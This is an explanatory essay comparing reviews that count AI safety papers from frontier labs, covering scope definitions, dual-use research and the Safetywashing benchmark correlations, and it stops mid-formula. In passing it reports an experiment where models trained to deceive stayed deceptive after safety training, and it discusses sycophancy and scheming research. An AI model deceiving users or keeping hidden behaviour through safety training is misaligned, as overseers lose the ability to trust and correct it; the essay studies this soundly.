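# Deciding what counts as safety research when classifying frontier lab papers

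## The reviews and the decisions behind their counts

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of it comes from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Since 2024, several groups have counted the safety papers that such companies publish and reported which subjects look neglected. In outline, a reviewer gathers a pool of papers (the corpus), keeps those that pass a stated test for being safety research (the inclusion rule), sorts them into research areas (the category scheme) and counts the papers in each area.

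The totals depend heavily on the rules for which papers count. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They found none on multi-agent safety, the study of risks that arise when AI systems interact with one another. Yet their text names relevant DeepMind work, including Melting Pot, a set of tests for how AI agents cooperate, and they explain in a footnote that their search rules excluded such papers. They acknowledge that the zero understates what the companies do, but it still informs their conclusion that multi-agent safety is one of three areas they expect to progress slowly without outside money.

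### Why people count safety papers

Delaney and colleagues wrote for foundations and government agencies that fund safety research and would rather not pay for work that companies will do anyway. Because companies keep some research to themselves, they paired the count of papers with an analysis of whether reputation, regulation or the prospect of a more useful product would push companies to work on each area. Three areas had few papers and weak incentives: multi-agent safety, "model organisms" (simple models deliberately built to show a dangerous trait so that researchers can study it), and "safety by design" (the search for kinds of AI that are safer from the start than today's). The authors warn that funders cannot choose projects from the count alone, since it doesn't measure how promising an area is or whether the research might itself do harm.

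In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) at the AI Disclosures Project of the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) compared five companies with six American universities. They argued that outside researchers need access to data on how AI products behave in use. In their keyword search, 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with high-risk subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. These results fit their view that outsiders lack the data to study such subjects, but papers on them are rare across the whole sample, and the difference between companies and universities is fairly small.

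Other people count research to rank the companies. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) wanted to check a ranking common in the AI safety community, which puts Anthropic first and OpenAI and DeepMind tied behind it. The trends went against this ranking, as safety's share of Anthropic's posts had fallen while its share of OpenAI's had risen. Finke did not take this as proof that Anthropic does less safety research, since its capabilities researchers may have started to post more.

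Company report cards also use publication records. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence that the institute's staff had arranged under 37 indicators. One indicator covers published research relevant to extreme risks. For it, the staff started from a list maintained by AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, and added newer research and companies that the list lacked. The institute says it wants to make companies' practices comparable and so put their reputations under pressure. It is hard to tell how much the papers affect a grade, because the indicator is one of four in its domain and each expert chose how to weigh them.

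Some counts compare countries instead. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that 44% of the most-cited AI safety articles have American-affiliated authors and 18% have Chinese-affiliated authors.

In the discussion of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter took the small total as "quite strong evidence" that most safety research comes from outside the top labs. That may well be right, but Delaney and colleagues counted only research from the three companies, and the commenter compared their total with a guess about how many preprints had appeared in the same period. Strauss and colleagues later added the OpenAI and Anthropic part of the IAPS dataset to their own.

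### Safety research, capabilities research and work that is both

Some papers are easy to classify. Delaney and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to be deceptive and then applied safety techniques. The models generally stayed deceptive. This is safety research on almost any definition. It shows that a danger may survive developers' precautions, and it does little to improve a product.

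Capabilities research is work whose main result is a model that can do more tasks or do them better. A clear example is a training method that raises a model's scores on mathematics problems.

The first difficulty is dual-use research, which in debates about safety papers means work that plausibly makes models both safer and more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rated as better. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique. It also made chatbots far more helpful, so a company that wanted only a better product would have good reason to use it.

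Delaney and colleagues say in a footnote that there is "no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research". Their discussion of individual areas shows that the overlap extends well beyond RLHF. To find out whether a model could do something dangerous, testers often have to make it better at the task first, with extra training or supporting software, and what they learn may help anyone who builds AI agents. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, may help engineers design stronger ones. Human feedback, interpretability and safety evaluations account for 59 of the 80 papers in the IAPS review. Not all of those papers have a capabilities benefit, and for interpretability the benefit is indirect. But a reviewer who excluded every paper with a possible capabilities benefit would have few left to count.

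### The main reviews compared

Three further projects cover the whole field and take their papers from conferences. The conference tracker (2026) used a language model to classify every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. Its makers wanted an overview that would help people decide which safety research to prioritise. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examined whether safety research at ten conferences deals with harm to Black communities, and found no safety paper whose abstract names these communities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used co-authorship to measure how isolated safety researchers are from AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as discrimination.

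| Review | Date | Labs or whole field | Period | Corpus | Counted as safety | Who did the labelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delaney and colleagues (IAPS review) | September 2024 | Labs: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | January 2022 to July 2024 | Company websites, plus preprints found by title keywords | 80 | The authors, with a language model as a check |
| Strauss and colleagues (SSRC review) | 2025 | Labs and universities: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; six US universities | January 2020 to March 2025 | 9,439 generative AI papers | 1,178 (12.5%) | Keyword filter, then OpenAI models |
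| Finke | January 2026 | Labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | From 2016, 2021 and 2023 respectively, to 2025 | 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts, 233 DeepMind papers | Shares over time, no total | A Google model, from titles only |
| Conference tracker | 2026 | Whole field: three conferences | 2019 to 2026, without NeurIPS 2026 | 55,794 papers | 2,328 (4.2%) | A DeepSeek model, from titles and abstracts |
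| Silva and Oduro | November 2026 | Whole field: ten conferences | 2020 to 2025 | 69,290 papers | 2,182 (3.1%) | DeepSeek models in two stages; a second model and one author checked samples |
| Roytburg and Miller | December 2025 | Whole field: twelve conferences | 2020 to 2025, without NeurIPS and ICML 2025 | 102,329 papers | 6,442 on safety or ethics, of which 2,874 purely safety | Keyword filter, then a language model |

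For the SSRC review, Strauss and colleagues included only papers on generative AI, and they counted more kinds of work as safety than the conference tracker does. The difference between the review's 12.5% and the tracker's 4.2% therefore doesn't show that labs and leading universities are three times as devoted to safety as the field at large.

In Strauss and colleagues' table describing the SSRC dataset, the row labelled "All Generative AI" must exclude safety papers. It lists 6,104 university papers and 2,157 company papers, which add up to 8,261, and only adding the 1,178 safety papers gives the stated total of 9,439. On that reading, 383 of the companies' 2,540 papers were safety papers (15%), compared with 795 of the universities' 6,899 (just under 12%).

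Two of the field-wide counts for 2025 are close. The conference tracker puts safety at 6.1% of accepted papers, and Silva and Oduro put it at 6.4%. But the two projects sort papers into nearly the same four classes, describe the safety class in terms of "frontier" models and misalignment, and use DeepSeek models to read the papers. Their agreement therefore suggests that the procedure gives stable results, but it is weak evidence that they define safety research correctly.

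The reviews' dates matter because the field is growing quickly. According to the conference tracker, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, and three quarters of the safety papers it lists date from 2025 or 2026. The IAPS review stops in July 2024, so an area where it found no papers may have many now, even under the same rules.

### The decisions in order

A reviewer faces five decisions, and each one works on what the earlier ones have let through.

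1. Which harms count, and at what stage of a product's life. Delaney and colleagues kept to large-scale accidents and misuse, and to research on building safe systems, while Strauss and colleagues also took in harms from products already on the market. This choice alone can remove most of a corpus. Silva and Oduro checked 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, and only 27% fell under safety by their own, narrower definition. Most of the rest went to reliability research or to general machine learning.

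2. What test dual-use work must pass. A reviewer might go by the aim that a paper's authors state, or by the effect the work is likely to have, and RLHF shows that the two can come apart. Silva and Oduro went by aim. They had a model judge how central safety was to each of 3,172 candidate papers and dropped the 990 in which it was a side note.

3. Where to look for papers, and whom to credit with them. Lab researchers publish on company websites, on preprint servers and at conferences, often with co-authors from elsewhere. Delaney and colleagues accepted a paper if the company had published it on its website or if the first author worked there. Strauss and colleagues used fractional authorship, which credits an institution with the share of a paper equal to its share of the authors. That shrinks their 383 company papers to 255.

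4. How to sort what remains. The IAPS and SSRC reviews both follow a single-label rule, under which each paper goes into the one category that fits best, so a paper that belongs to two areas vanishes from one of them. In the SSRC review several papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, ended up under alignment and other headings, although a different category mentions sycophancy in its definition. It also matters when the reviewer draws up the categories. Delaney and colleagues took their eleven from existing research agendas before they sorted any papers, and two of the eleven stayed empty. Had they built the scheme from the papers they collected, it would have had no row for multi-agent safety at all.

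5. How to read a category that comes out empty or thin, an apparent gap. Perhaps nobody at the labs works on the subject. Perhaps people do and the company does not publish it, which Delaney and colleagues think especially likely for robustness, meaning how well a system keeps working on unusual or deliberately hostile inputs, because a paper about defences can help attackers. Or the papers exist in public and one of the first four decisions removed them, as happened with Melting Pot.

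## Choosing which harms and stages count

A reviewer who defines safety research decides which harms count and which stages of a model's life count, and these two decisions are easy to confuse. The first is whether to count only work on catastrophes or also work on discrimination, privacy loss and bad medical advice. The second is whether to count only work on building a model or also work on what happens once people use it. Someone who cares only about catastrophes might still want to count research on monitoring released models, since a catastrophe could well begin with one. Most published reviews settle both questions in a single definition, which is one reason their totals are hard to compare.

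### Four definitions

Delaney and colleagues count technical research into "safe AI development", by which they mean building AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They exclude corrections to systems already in use and technical governance, such as ways to make a model harder to steal. They also exclude systemic safety, which is work on the surroundings in which AI operates, such as using AI to strengthen computer security against AI-enabled attacks.

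None of these exclusions follows from the focus on large-scale risk. A stolen model or a wave of automated cyberattacks could do harm on a very large scale, and the authors describe the excluded work as potentially valuable for reducing AI risks. They count research that changes how a developer builds a model, but one of their eleven categories doesn't fit this criterion neatly. It covers ways to keep a model from doing harm when it is inclined to act against its developer's wishes, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the main examples concern models already deployed, at least inside the company.

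Strauss and colleagues explicitly define their scope in contrast to this. They count technical and policy research at every stage of a model's life, including work that identifies or reduces harms from AI and work that makes models safer or more reliable. They set no minimum severity for harms and count reliability in its own right, so a paper about reducing factual errors can qualify even if it mentions no danger.

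The published definition joins "identifying and reducing harms" to "implementing measures" with "and/or", but the instructions given to the language model that classified the papers use "and". Read literally, the instructions would exclude a paper that measures a harm but offers no remedy. It is unclear how strictly the model applied them.

Silva and Oduro call their definitions "our main design decision". They had a language model assign each paper to exactly one of four classes. Safety covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Ethics covers harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination and privacy loss. A third class covers research on the reliability of narrow or deployed models and on explaining their outputs, and the fourth covers everything else. The safety definition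 comes largely from the companies' frontier safety frameworks, documents in which developers state which dangerous capabilities would trigger extra precautions.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) set the broadest scope, in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and a general term for some stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". They added papers by working outwards from eleven influential works. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates, after removing papers that were not mainly about AI, that did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms in their stated motivation, or that were too tied to one application to offer broader insights.

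None of these criteria sets a minimum severity for harm. The largest group of papers that met them deals with noise and outliers in data, such as mislabelled training examples. The smallest group deals with undesirable behaviour. It includes papers on systems that bypass their own reward signals and the few papers that discuss existential risk directly.

### Four papers under the four definitions

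Unlearning means removing something from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers first studied it for privacy, because European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) tests how well unlearning protects privacy. All five authors worked at Google DeepMind.

To test unlearning, an attacker examines the model and tries to tell whether a given person's data was ever in the training set. If unlearning has worked, the attacker should be unable to tell. Earlier studies had mostly used one attacker for all examples. Hayes and colleagues tailored the attack to each example and found that the usual tests had overestimated how much privacy unlearning provides. Two of the leading methods also increased leakage for more than half of the training examples that nobody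 had asked to remove.

Delaney and colleagues mention this paper in a footnote and exclude it, calling such work valuable but likely less relevant to large-scale risks. They do have an unlearning category, with two papers, which covers removing dangerous knowledge, such as biology that would help someone design a weapon. Whether an unlearning paper counts therefore depends on what the model is supposed to forget. This is consistent with their definition, but they depart from it when they discuss what would push companies to work on unlearning. They cite the European right to be forgotten and the embarrassment of leaking personal information, which are incentives to do the privacy research that their count excludes.

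Part of the excluded paper's lesson also applies to weapons knowledge. Testing against a weak attacker makes an unlearning method look better than it is, presumably whatever the model is meant to forget. But the two cases differ, because someone testing for weapons knowledge cares much more about whether the model can still help than whether it once saw a particular document.

One example of a bias study is the 2024 work by Hofmann and colleagues, in which language models made racist decisions about people based on their dialect. Silva and Oduro cite it as evidence of covert racism in the models. An example of sycophancy research is the 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues. Strauss and colleagues summarise it as showing that models tend to favour agreeable, well-written answers over better ones, probably because of training on human feedback.

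The hardest case is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which describes how the company's language model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Formal verification means proving mathematically, in a form a computer can check, that a program has a stated property. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source code for bugs. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team did the work with a company called Theorem. They say they did it because AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, so the standard defences against cyberattacks no longer suffice.

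The table applies each review's written definition to the four papers, ignoring the dates and databases each review covered. Only one entry, the exclusion of Hayes and colleagues from the IAPS review, reflects a decision that a reviewer recorded. The other entries are inferences from the definitions' wording.

| Paper | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues | Silva and Oduro | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) |
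| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlearning for privacy (Hayes and colleagues) | Out | In | Ethics, most likely | In by subject, but its abstract has none of the three safety search words |
| Dialect bias (Hofmann and colleagues) | Out | In | Ethics | In only if the authors present it as a need for safe AI |
| Sycophancy (Sharma and colleagues) | In, as a form of dishonesty | In | Safety if presented as misalignment, otherwise perhaps reliability | Probably in |
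| Proofs for open-source software (Anthropic) | Out, as systemic safety | Probably in | Probably not safety | Probably out |

Sycophancy research comes closest to counting as safety research under every definition, but reviewers could agree to include a paper on it and still disagree about which harm it addresses. Delaney and colleagues treat sycophancy as an early case of a model deceiving its users, and they want honest systems partly because dishonest ones could hide harmful plans. Strauss and colleagues treat it as a trait of a commercial product that may come from pressure to keep users engaged.

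The software proofs fall outside most of these definitions because they make ordinary software safer and leave the AI system unchanged. The harm itself is serious enough for even the narrowest definition, since the companies' own frameworks list offensive cyber operations among the dangers. Delaney and colleagues exclude this sort of defensive work, and Silva and Oduro define safety as work on AI systems themselves. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would look for a stated need for safe AI algorithms, but Anthropic states a need for secure code. Strauss and colleagues could include the proofs as a way to reduce harms from AI, though their instructions to the classifying model also refer to making models safer.

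A careless reviewer could count the work under the IAPS review's "safety by design" category, which covers formal proofs that an AI system will behave in certain ways. Anthropic's proofs are about the libraries, not Claude's behavior.

### The case for a narrow scope

A narrow count helps readers who have a specific question. Someone who funds research on catastrophic risk wants to know whether anyone at the labs is working on deceptive models, for example, and cannot learn that from a total that also includes papers on hate speech and factual errors. Papers on noisy data are the largest group in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's broad corpus, and a company could publish many of them without publishing anything on loss of control.

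Silva and Oduro give two further reasons for using the narrow definition. It determines which risks lead companies to act under their frameworks, and it keeps general reliability improvements from being counted as safety. Unusually, they adopt the narrow scope in order to criticise it. Developers wrote the frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation, and most frameworks (NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions) set no threshold at which discrimination would trigger safeguards. A reviewer who uses the frameworks' list of harms is therefore judging companies by a standard they chose themselves.

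That is a serious objection to ranking companies by a narrow count. It is a weaker objection when a funder uses the same count to find where work on catastrophes is missing.

They also found that, even under a narrow definition, only 28 of their 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about scheming and deception, biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, or control of models that might be misaligned. They conclude that the catastrophic risks used to make the field's public case are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work. This probably goes too far, because another 761 papers were about interpretability, which people pursue partly in the hope of detecting deception in models. The corpus also leaves out preprints and industry reports, where labs may well publish their work on these subjects. Still, the figure shows that a paper can meet a narrow definition without directly studying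 a catastrophe.

### The case for a broad scope

Strauss and colleagues, writing in 2025, start from harms that have already reached the courts. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, faces lawsuits alleging that they encouraged self-harm among teenagers. At the time, AI developers also faced nearly 30 copyright suits, and invented material in legal documents had become a liability for lawyers. A definition of safety that omits all these harms will seem odd to many people.

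They also argue that tests before release are a poor guide to behaviour afterwards. A model's output varies with the prompt and the context. A business that builds on a model through its programming interface may lack the safeguards in the developer's own app. Researchers build test sets from failures they already know about, so the tests reveal little about new ones. This argument is more persuasive for readers who worry mainly about catastrophes, because they can accept it without worrying about other harms. If laboratory tests miss how models behave in use, they may also miss the early signs of a catastrophe.

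Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who approach safety from other angles, mislead the public about what the field does, and provoke resistance to safety measures among people who doubt predictions of existential catastrophe. They place AI safety in the tradition of safety engineering for aircraft, medicines and power plants, which has mostly dealt with ordinary failures. They also grant that existential risk remains a significant subject for research and policy.

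The review's evidence is partly circular. It presents the breadth of the literature as a challenge to the narrow view, but its search included the word "robust", so it was bound to find papers on robustness to noise. It also required each paper to state a need for safe AI, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. The review does show that many researchers use the word "safety" broadly, but that isn't a strong reason for a reviewer with a question about catastrophes to do the same.

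Defenders of a narrow scope can accept that other harms matter, though some rank the harms. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that other issues cease to matter once everyone is extinct, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called the replacement of humans by digital intelligence a more serious threat than bias. Silva and Oduro answer that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who is defining it, and that anti-Black racism has been one. A reviewer can count papers without settling this dispute over priorities if they state plainly which harms the count covers.

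Those who favor a narrow definition have no comparable reply on stages. Focusing on large-scale harm is no reason to ignore released systems, and the only explanation Delaney and colleagues give is that they explore a subset of the relevant work. A reviewer could be strict about harms and still count work from every stage. Silva and Oduro come closest to this, since their safety class includes monitoring, safeguards and policy.

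### Where safety ends and ethics begins

Silva and Oduro use rules to separate safety papers from ethics papers in borderline cases. They classify papers on social bias in language models as ethics, unless a paper studies bias mainly as a problem for frontier models, for instance through red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad outputs). They count methods that protect personal data during training as ethics but attacks that extract training data from a large language model as safety, so papers on preventing and demonstrating the same leak can fall into different categories.

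Several papers in the corpus found that toxicity filters or alignment training harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Under the rules, these papers count as ethics rather than safety, even though the harms are side effects of safety techniques. A lab that checked whether its own safety training treated some users worse might therefore get no credit for safety research.

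Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, separated ethics from safety research by source. Their ethics corpus is everything published at two conferences, AIES and FAccT. Their safety corpus combines the 383 papers from their earlier review with 1,397 more from individual researchers and 35 labs, including Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, filtered by the earlier review's exclusion criteria. This method is easy to repeat, but it classifies a paper by where it was published. Silva and Oduro found about two thirds of ethics papers at general machine learning and language conferences, so a corpus drawn from ethics conferences misses most of them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance in both corpora, even though they had built them separately.

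The size of a safety count, though, may depend less on the border with ethics than on the border with reliability. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those from an earlier project by Roytburg and Miller. They agreed on 81% of the papers that the earlier project had called ethics and moved only 5% to safety. Of the papers it had called safety, they rejected most and moved just under 10% to ethics and 31% to reliability. Silva and Oduro suggest that readers who prefer a broader definition of safety add the reliability class back in.

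### Gaps that the scope settles in advance

A reviewer cannot find a shortage of research in an area that their definition of safety excludes. The three neglected areas in the IAPS review all come from its eleven categories, none of which covers bias, correcting released systems or defending against cyberattacks. Delaney and colleagues state these exclusions in the introduction, but someone who sees only the results table can't tell whether the labs publish a great deal on these subjects or nothing. Strauss and colleagues counted research on ethics and bias as safety research, so they could report that it "now only receives attention from academic researchers". The two sets of gaps don't contradict each other, because the reviews covered different subjects.

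Silva and Oduro find that research on race falls under ethics, but acknowledge that this is "partly true by construction". They offer three measures that they say do not depend on the class label. One is the share of safety papers that mention race, which they report as 8 out of 2,182. This measure does depend on the label, because the rule that classifies social bias as ethics had already removed many of the papers that would mention race from the safety class.

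The other two measures are more robust because they would stay the same even if a reviewer classified all 254 papers that focus on race as safety research. Only 3 of those papers use safety vocabulary to describe the harm, and 55% appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of the corpus.

Scope can distort trends as well. Suppose Anthropic moved researchers from testing its models for hacking ability to proving that widely used software is secure. The company's safety output would fall under the IAPS definition, although the same people would be working against the same danger. The easiest safeguard is for reviewers to list the papers they rejected as out of scope, with the reason for each, as Delaney and colleagues did in their footnote on privacy unlearning. Readers with a different question could then add those papers back to the count.

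## Testing papers that serve both safety and capabilities

Once a reviewer has settled which harms count, dual-use papers are the hardest left to classify. The reviewer can ask why the authors did the work, what the paper contains, how much it advances capabilities, and whether the company would have paid for it regardless of its safety value. The answers often support different classifications, so a rule that asks only for "safety-relevant" papers doesn't specify which answer should decide.

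### Stated motive

Riedel and Deibel (2020) give a detailed rule based on motive in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. They collected research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A paper's contents must be "directly motivated by, and substantively inform," the challenge of making TAI turn out well. The paper need not mention TAI, but they exclude it if someone would probably have written it even without concerns about TAI safety. It must also have substantive content on safety, "not just AI capabilities".

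Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021) turned the rule into a labelling task in *RAFT*, which tests how well language models do sorting usually given to research assistants. One of its 11 tasks is to decide which papers are TAI safety research, with the full rule as the instructions. Crowd workers who followed the rule scored lower than GPT-3. One labelled example, on the dataset page *TAI safety research*, is a paper by Yarats and colleagues on a more stable way to train a reinforcement learning system. According to its abstract, the method handles noisy observations better than earlier ones. The paper is labelled "not TAI safety research", though a reviewer who counted every paper that reports a gain in robustness would have included it.

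Riedel and Deibel had practical reasons for judging papers by motive. They wanted to help donors assess organisations and to help researchers who care about the safety of transformative AI (TAI) find each other's work. They could not have handled every paper that is merely relevant to safety, since that would include most papers on adversarial examples. They also wanted to include researchers at institutions where talk of TAI would seem odd, so they could not rely on searching for the term.

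They admit that judging motive is "inherently subjective". In RAFT's documentation, Riedel adds that they invented the criteria themselves and "undoubtedly made mistakes" in applying them.

One commenter on the database, who had co-written some of the disputed research, pointed to two robustness papers with the same first author and year of publication. The database included the one with DeepMind co-authors and omitted the other, which had four times as many citations. It also listed much of DeepMind's work on adversarial robustness but omitted university papers on almost identical topics, including some that DeepMind had followed up. The commenter suspected that the compilers were treating an organisation's brand as evidence of motive. Riedel agreed that this could contribute to a bias, but proposed to fix it by dropping most of the DeepMind papers as well.

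In the same exchange, Riedel explained that "motivation" meant that a topic was unusually likely to lead to results on TAI safety, not that the authors were altruistic. Riedel's test is different from judging motives, and harder for a non-specialist to apply, because it requires forecasting where a line of research will go. Riedel acknowledged this and asked for expert collaborators.

Authors can also tailor their stated motive to the reader. The commenter imagined a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit devoted to AI safety, on verification, which means proving that a neural network's behaviour stays within set limits. Riedel granted that such a paper might well be included, partly because its authors would spell out a link to TAI. Riedel also granted that the link might be less substantial than it looked to a layman, and on reflection thought the paper should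 be left out.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) describes several pressures that encourage this sort of framing. Researchers present capabilities work as safety work to appeal to funders, and companies do it to look responsible, especially when the public or regulators are watching. People also tend to accept research from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety research by default, even when it is "one reframing and a new author list away" from an ordinary capabilities paper. The paper doesn't measure how common any of this is. But changing the first two sentences of an abstract is easy, so a reviewer who ranks companies by stated motive is partly ranking them by how they word their introductions.

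Motive works better for the purpose Riedel and Deibel had in mind. A donor looking for people committed to a problem has good reason to ask what they are trying to do, and can talk to them before funding them.

### Content

Delaney and colleagues judged each paper by its relevance to safe AI development, as they defined it, regardless of motive. They read the title and abstract, and the rest of the paper if they were unsure. A dual-use paper could qualify however much it also improved a product. This standard was workable for them because they covered only three companies over two and a half years.

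The main advantage of this test is that other people can check the results without guessing the authors' intentions. The IAPS team published its list of papers with the category it gave each one, so anyone who doubts a category can compare it with the paper.

Relevance to safety is a matter of degree, though, with no natural cutoff. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists several kinds of capabilities research that also help safety. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, makes models both more accurate and more robust. An agent with a better model of the world can do more and may also cause fewer unintended consequences. If such benefits were enough to qualify a paper, much of machine learning would count as safety research. A reviewer needs another criterion, such as requiring that safety be the paper's main result, and should state it in the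 inclusion rule.

Relying on abstracts also lets a paper's stated motive affect its classification again. Suppose two teams train a model by checking each step of its mathematical reasoning. One abstract presents the method as a way to supervise systems that people cannot fully check (scalable oversight), and the other as a way to get more answers right. A reviewer who relies on abstracts might include the first paper and reject the second. Ren and colleagues say this confusion occurs in practice, with researchers increasingly using "scalable oversight" for step-by-step feedback and better mathematics scores. Delaney and colleagues read further when they were unsure, but that helps only if the abstract leaves the reviewer unsure, and a well-written one may not.

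A reviewer can classify these papers more easily by ignoring the framing and checking what the experiment measured. If the only outcome is accuracy on mathematics problems, the paper has shown a gain in capabilities, even if its introduction presents the work as safety research. If the team also measured whether a weaker supervisor could catch a stronger model's errors, the paper also has a result about oversight.

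### Effect on capabilities

A third approach is to measure the overlap between safety and capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that intelligence can help or harm safety. A more capable model may avoid accidents, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. They compare two possible successors to a model. Both score better on a safety measure, but the second also has better general capabilities. Only the first is clearly safer, because the second's extra capability, which they call a "capabilities externality", may cancel the safety gain.

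They therefore ask researchers to report how any new method affects both a safety measure and a stand-in for general capability, such as image recognition accuracy. Safety research should improve the balance between the two. More cautious researchers should try to leave general capabilities unchanged.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also refer to a "safety-capabilities ratio", but the two quantities have no common unit, so the ratio can't be calculated. Their own example suggests a more usable method. They plotted how well image-recognition models detect anomalies (inputs unlike anything in their training data) against how accurate the models are. Ordinary models get better at detecting anomalies as they get more accurate, so developers would get some improvement by default. A technique makes a distinct contribution to safety if it raises a model's anomaly detection above that trend.

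Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the objection that researchers must advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. They reply that many neglected problems need no such advance, and that the rest of the field will supply more capable models anyway. The objection has some force, since certain dangerous traits may appear only in models more capable than today's, as Delaney and colleagues note. That is a reason to give safety researchers access to the strongest models, but it doesn't make a paper on how to build those models safety research.

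### How *Safetywashing* measured the overlap

Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, applied the same idea to safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to report progress. They wanted to know whether these tests measure anything other than general capability. Their method has three steps.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominated because of its units.

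2. They boiled the 12 scores down to one number per model. To do this they used the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. If *B* is the table of rescaled scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and *PC*₁ is the list of weights, then the capabilities score of model *i* is (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ. This single number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, a large model, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

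3. They took the same models' scores on each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. Then they calculated the Spearman correlation with the capabilities score, which compares two rankings. It is 100% if both rankings put the models in the same order, about zero if the rankings are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

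The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation with capabilities is about as distinct from capability as one capability test is from another. In the study, anything below 40% counted as low.

| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, or a model standing in for them, prefer the answers | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
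| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| The model recognises moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| The model avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| The model answers hard questions used in oversight research | GPQA | 77.7% |
| | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| The model copes with tricky or altered text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| | AdvGLUE | 65.5% |
| The model shows less social bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
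| | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −37.3% |
| The model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) | Three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| The model behaves less harmfully in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| The model flatters users less | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| The model knows less that would help with weapons or cyberattacks | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

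The team estimates that about half of the safety benchmarks mostly track general capability. A company could raise its scores on these just by training a bigger model. The team found much the same pattern when it used training compute instead of the capabilities score.

The negative figures mean that more capable models did worse. The stronger chat models were more sycophantic and had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Ordinary progress in capabilities makes these problems worse, so a paper that reduces them is hard to mistake for capabilities research.

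Ren and colleagues argue that nobody could have predicted this pattern by reasoning about the research areas. People had argued equally plausibly that robustness is the same thing as capability and that it is separate. In the data, models' ability to cope with altered text correlated with capability, but their resistance to jailbreaks did not. This is evidence against judging from an abstract whether a whole area is really capabilities work.

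Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, shows how much can depend on the choice of measure. On one measure, the Brier score, models' results correlated 95.5% with their accuracy on a general knowledge test. On another, the root mean square calibration error, the figure was 20.1%. The reason is visible in the formula. The Brier score is the sum of two terms,

E[(*p* − *c*)²] + E[*p*(1 − *p*)],

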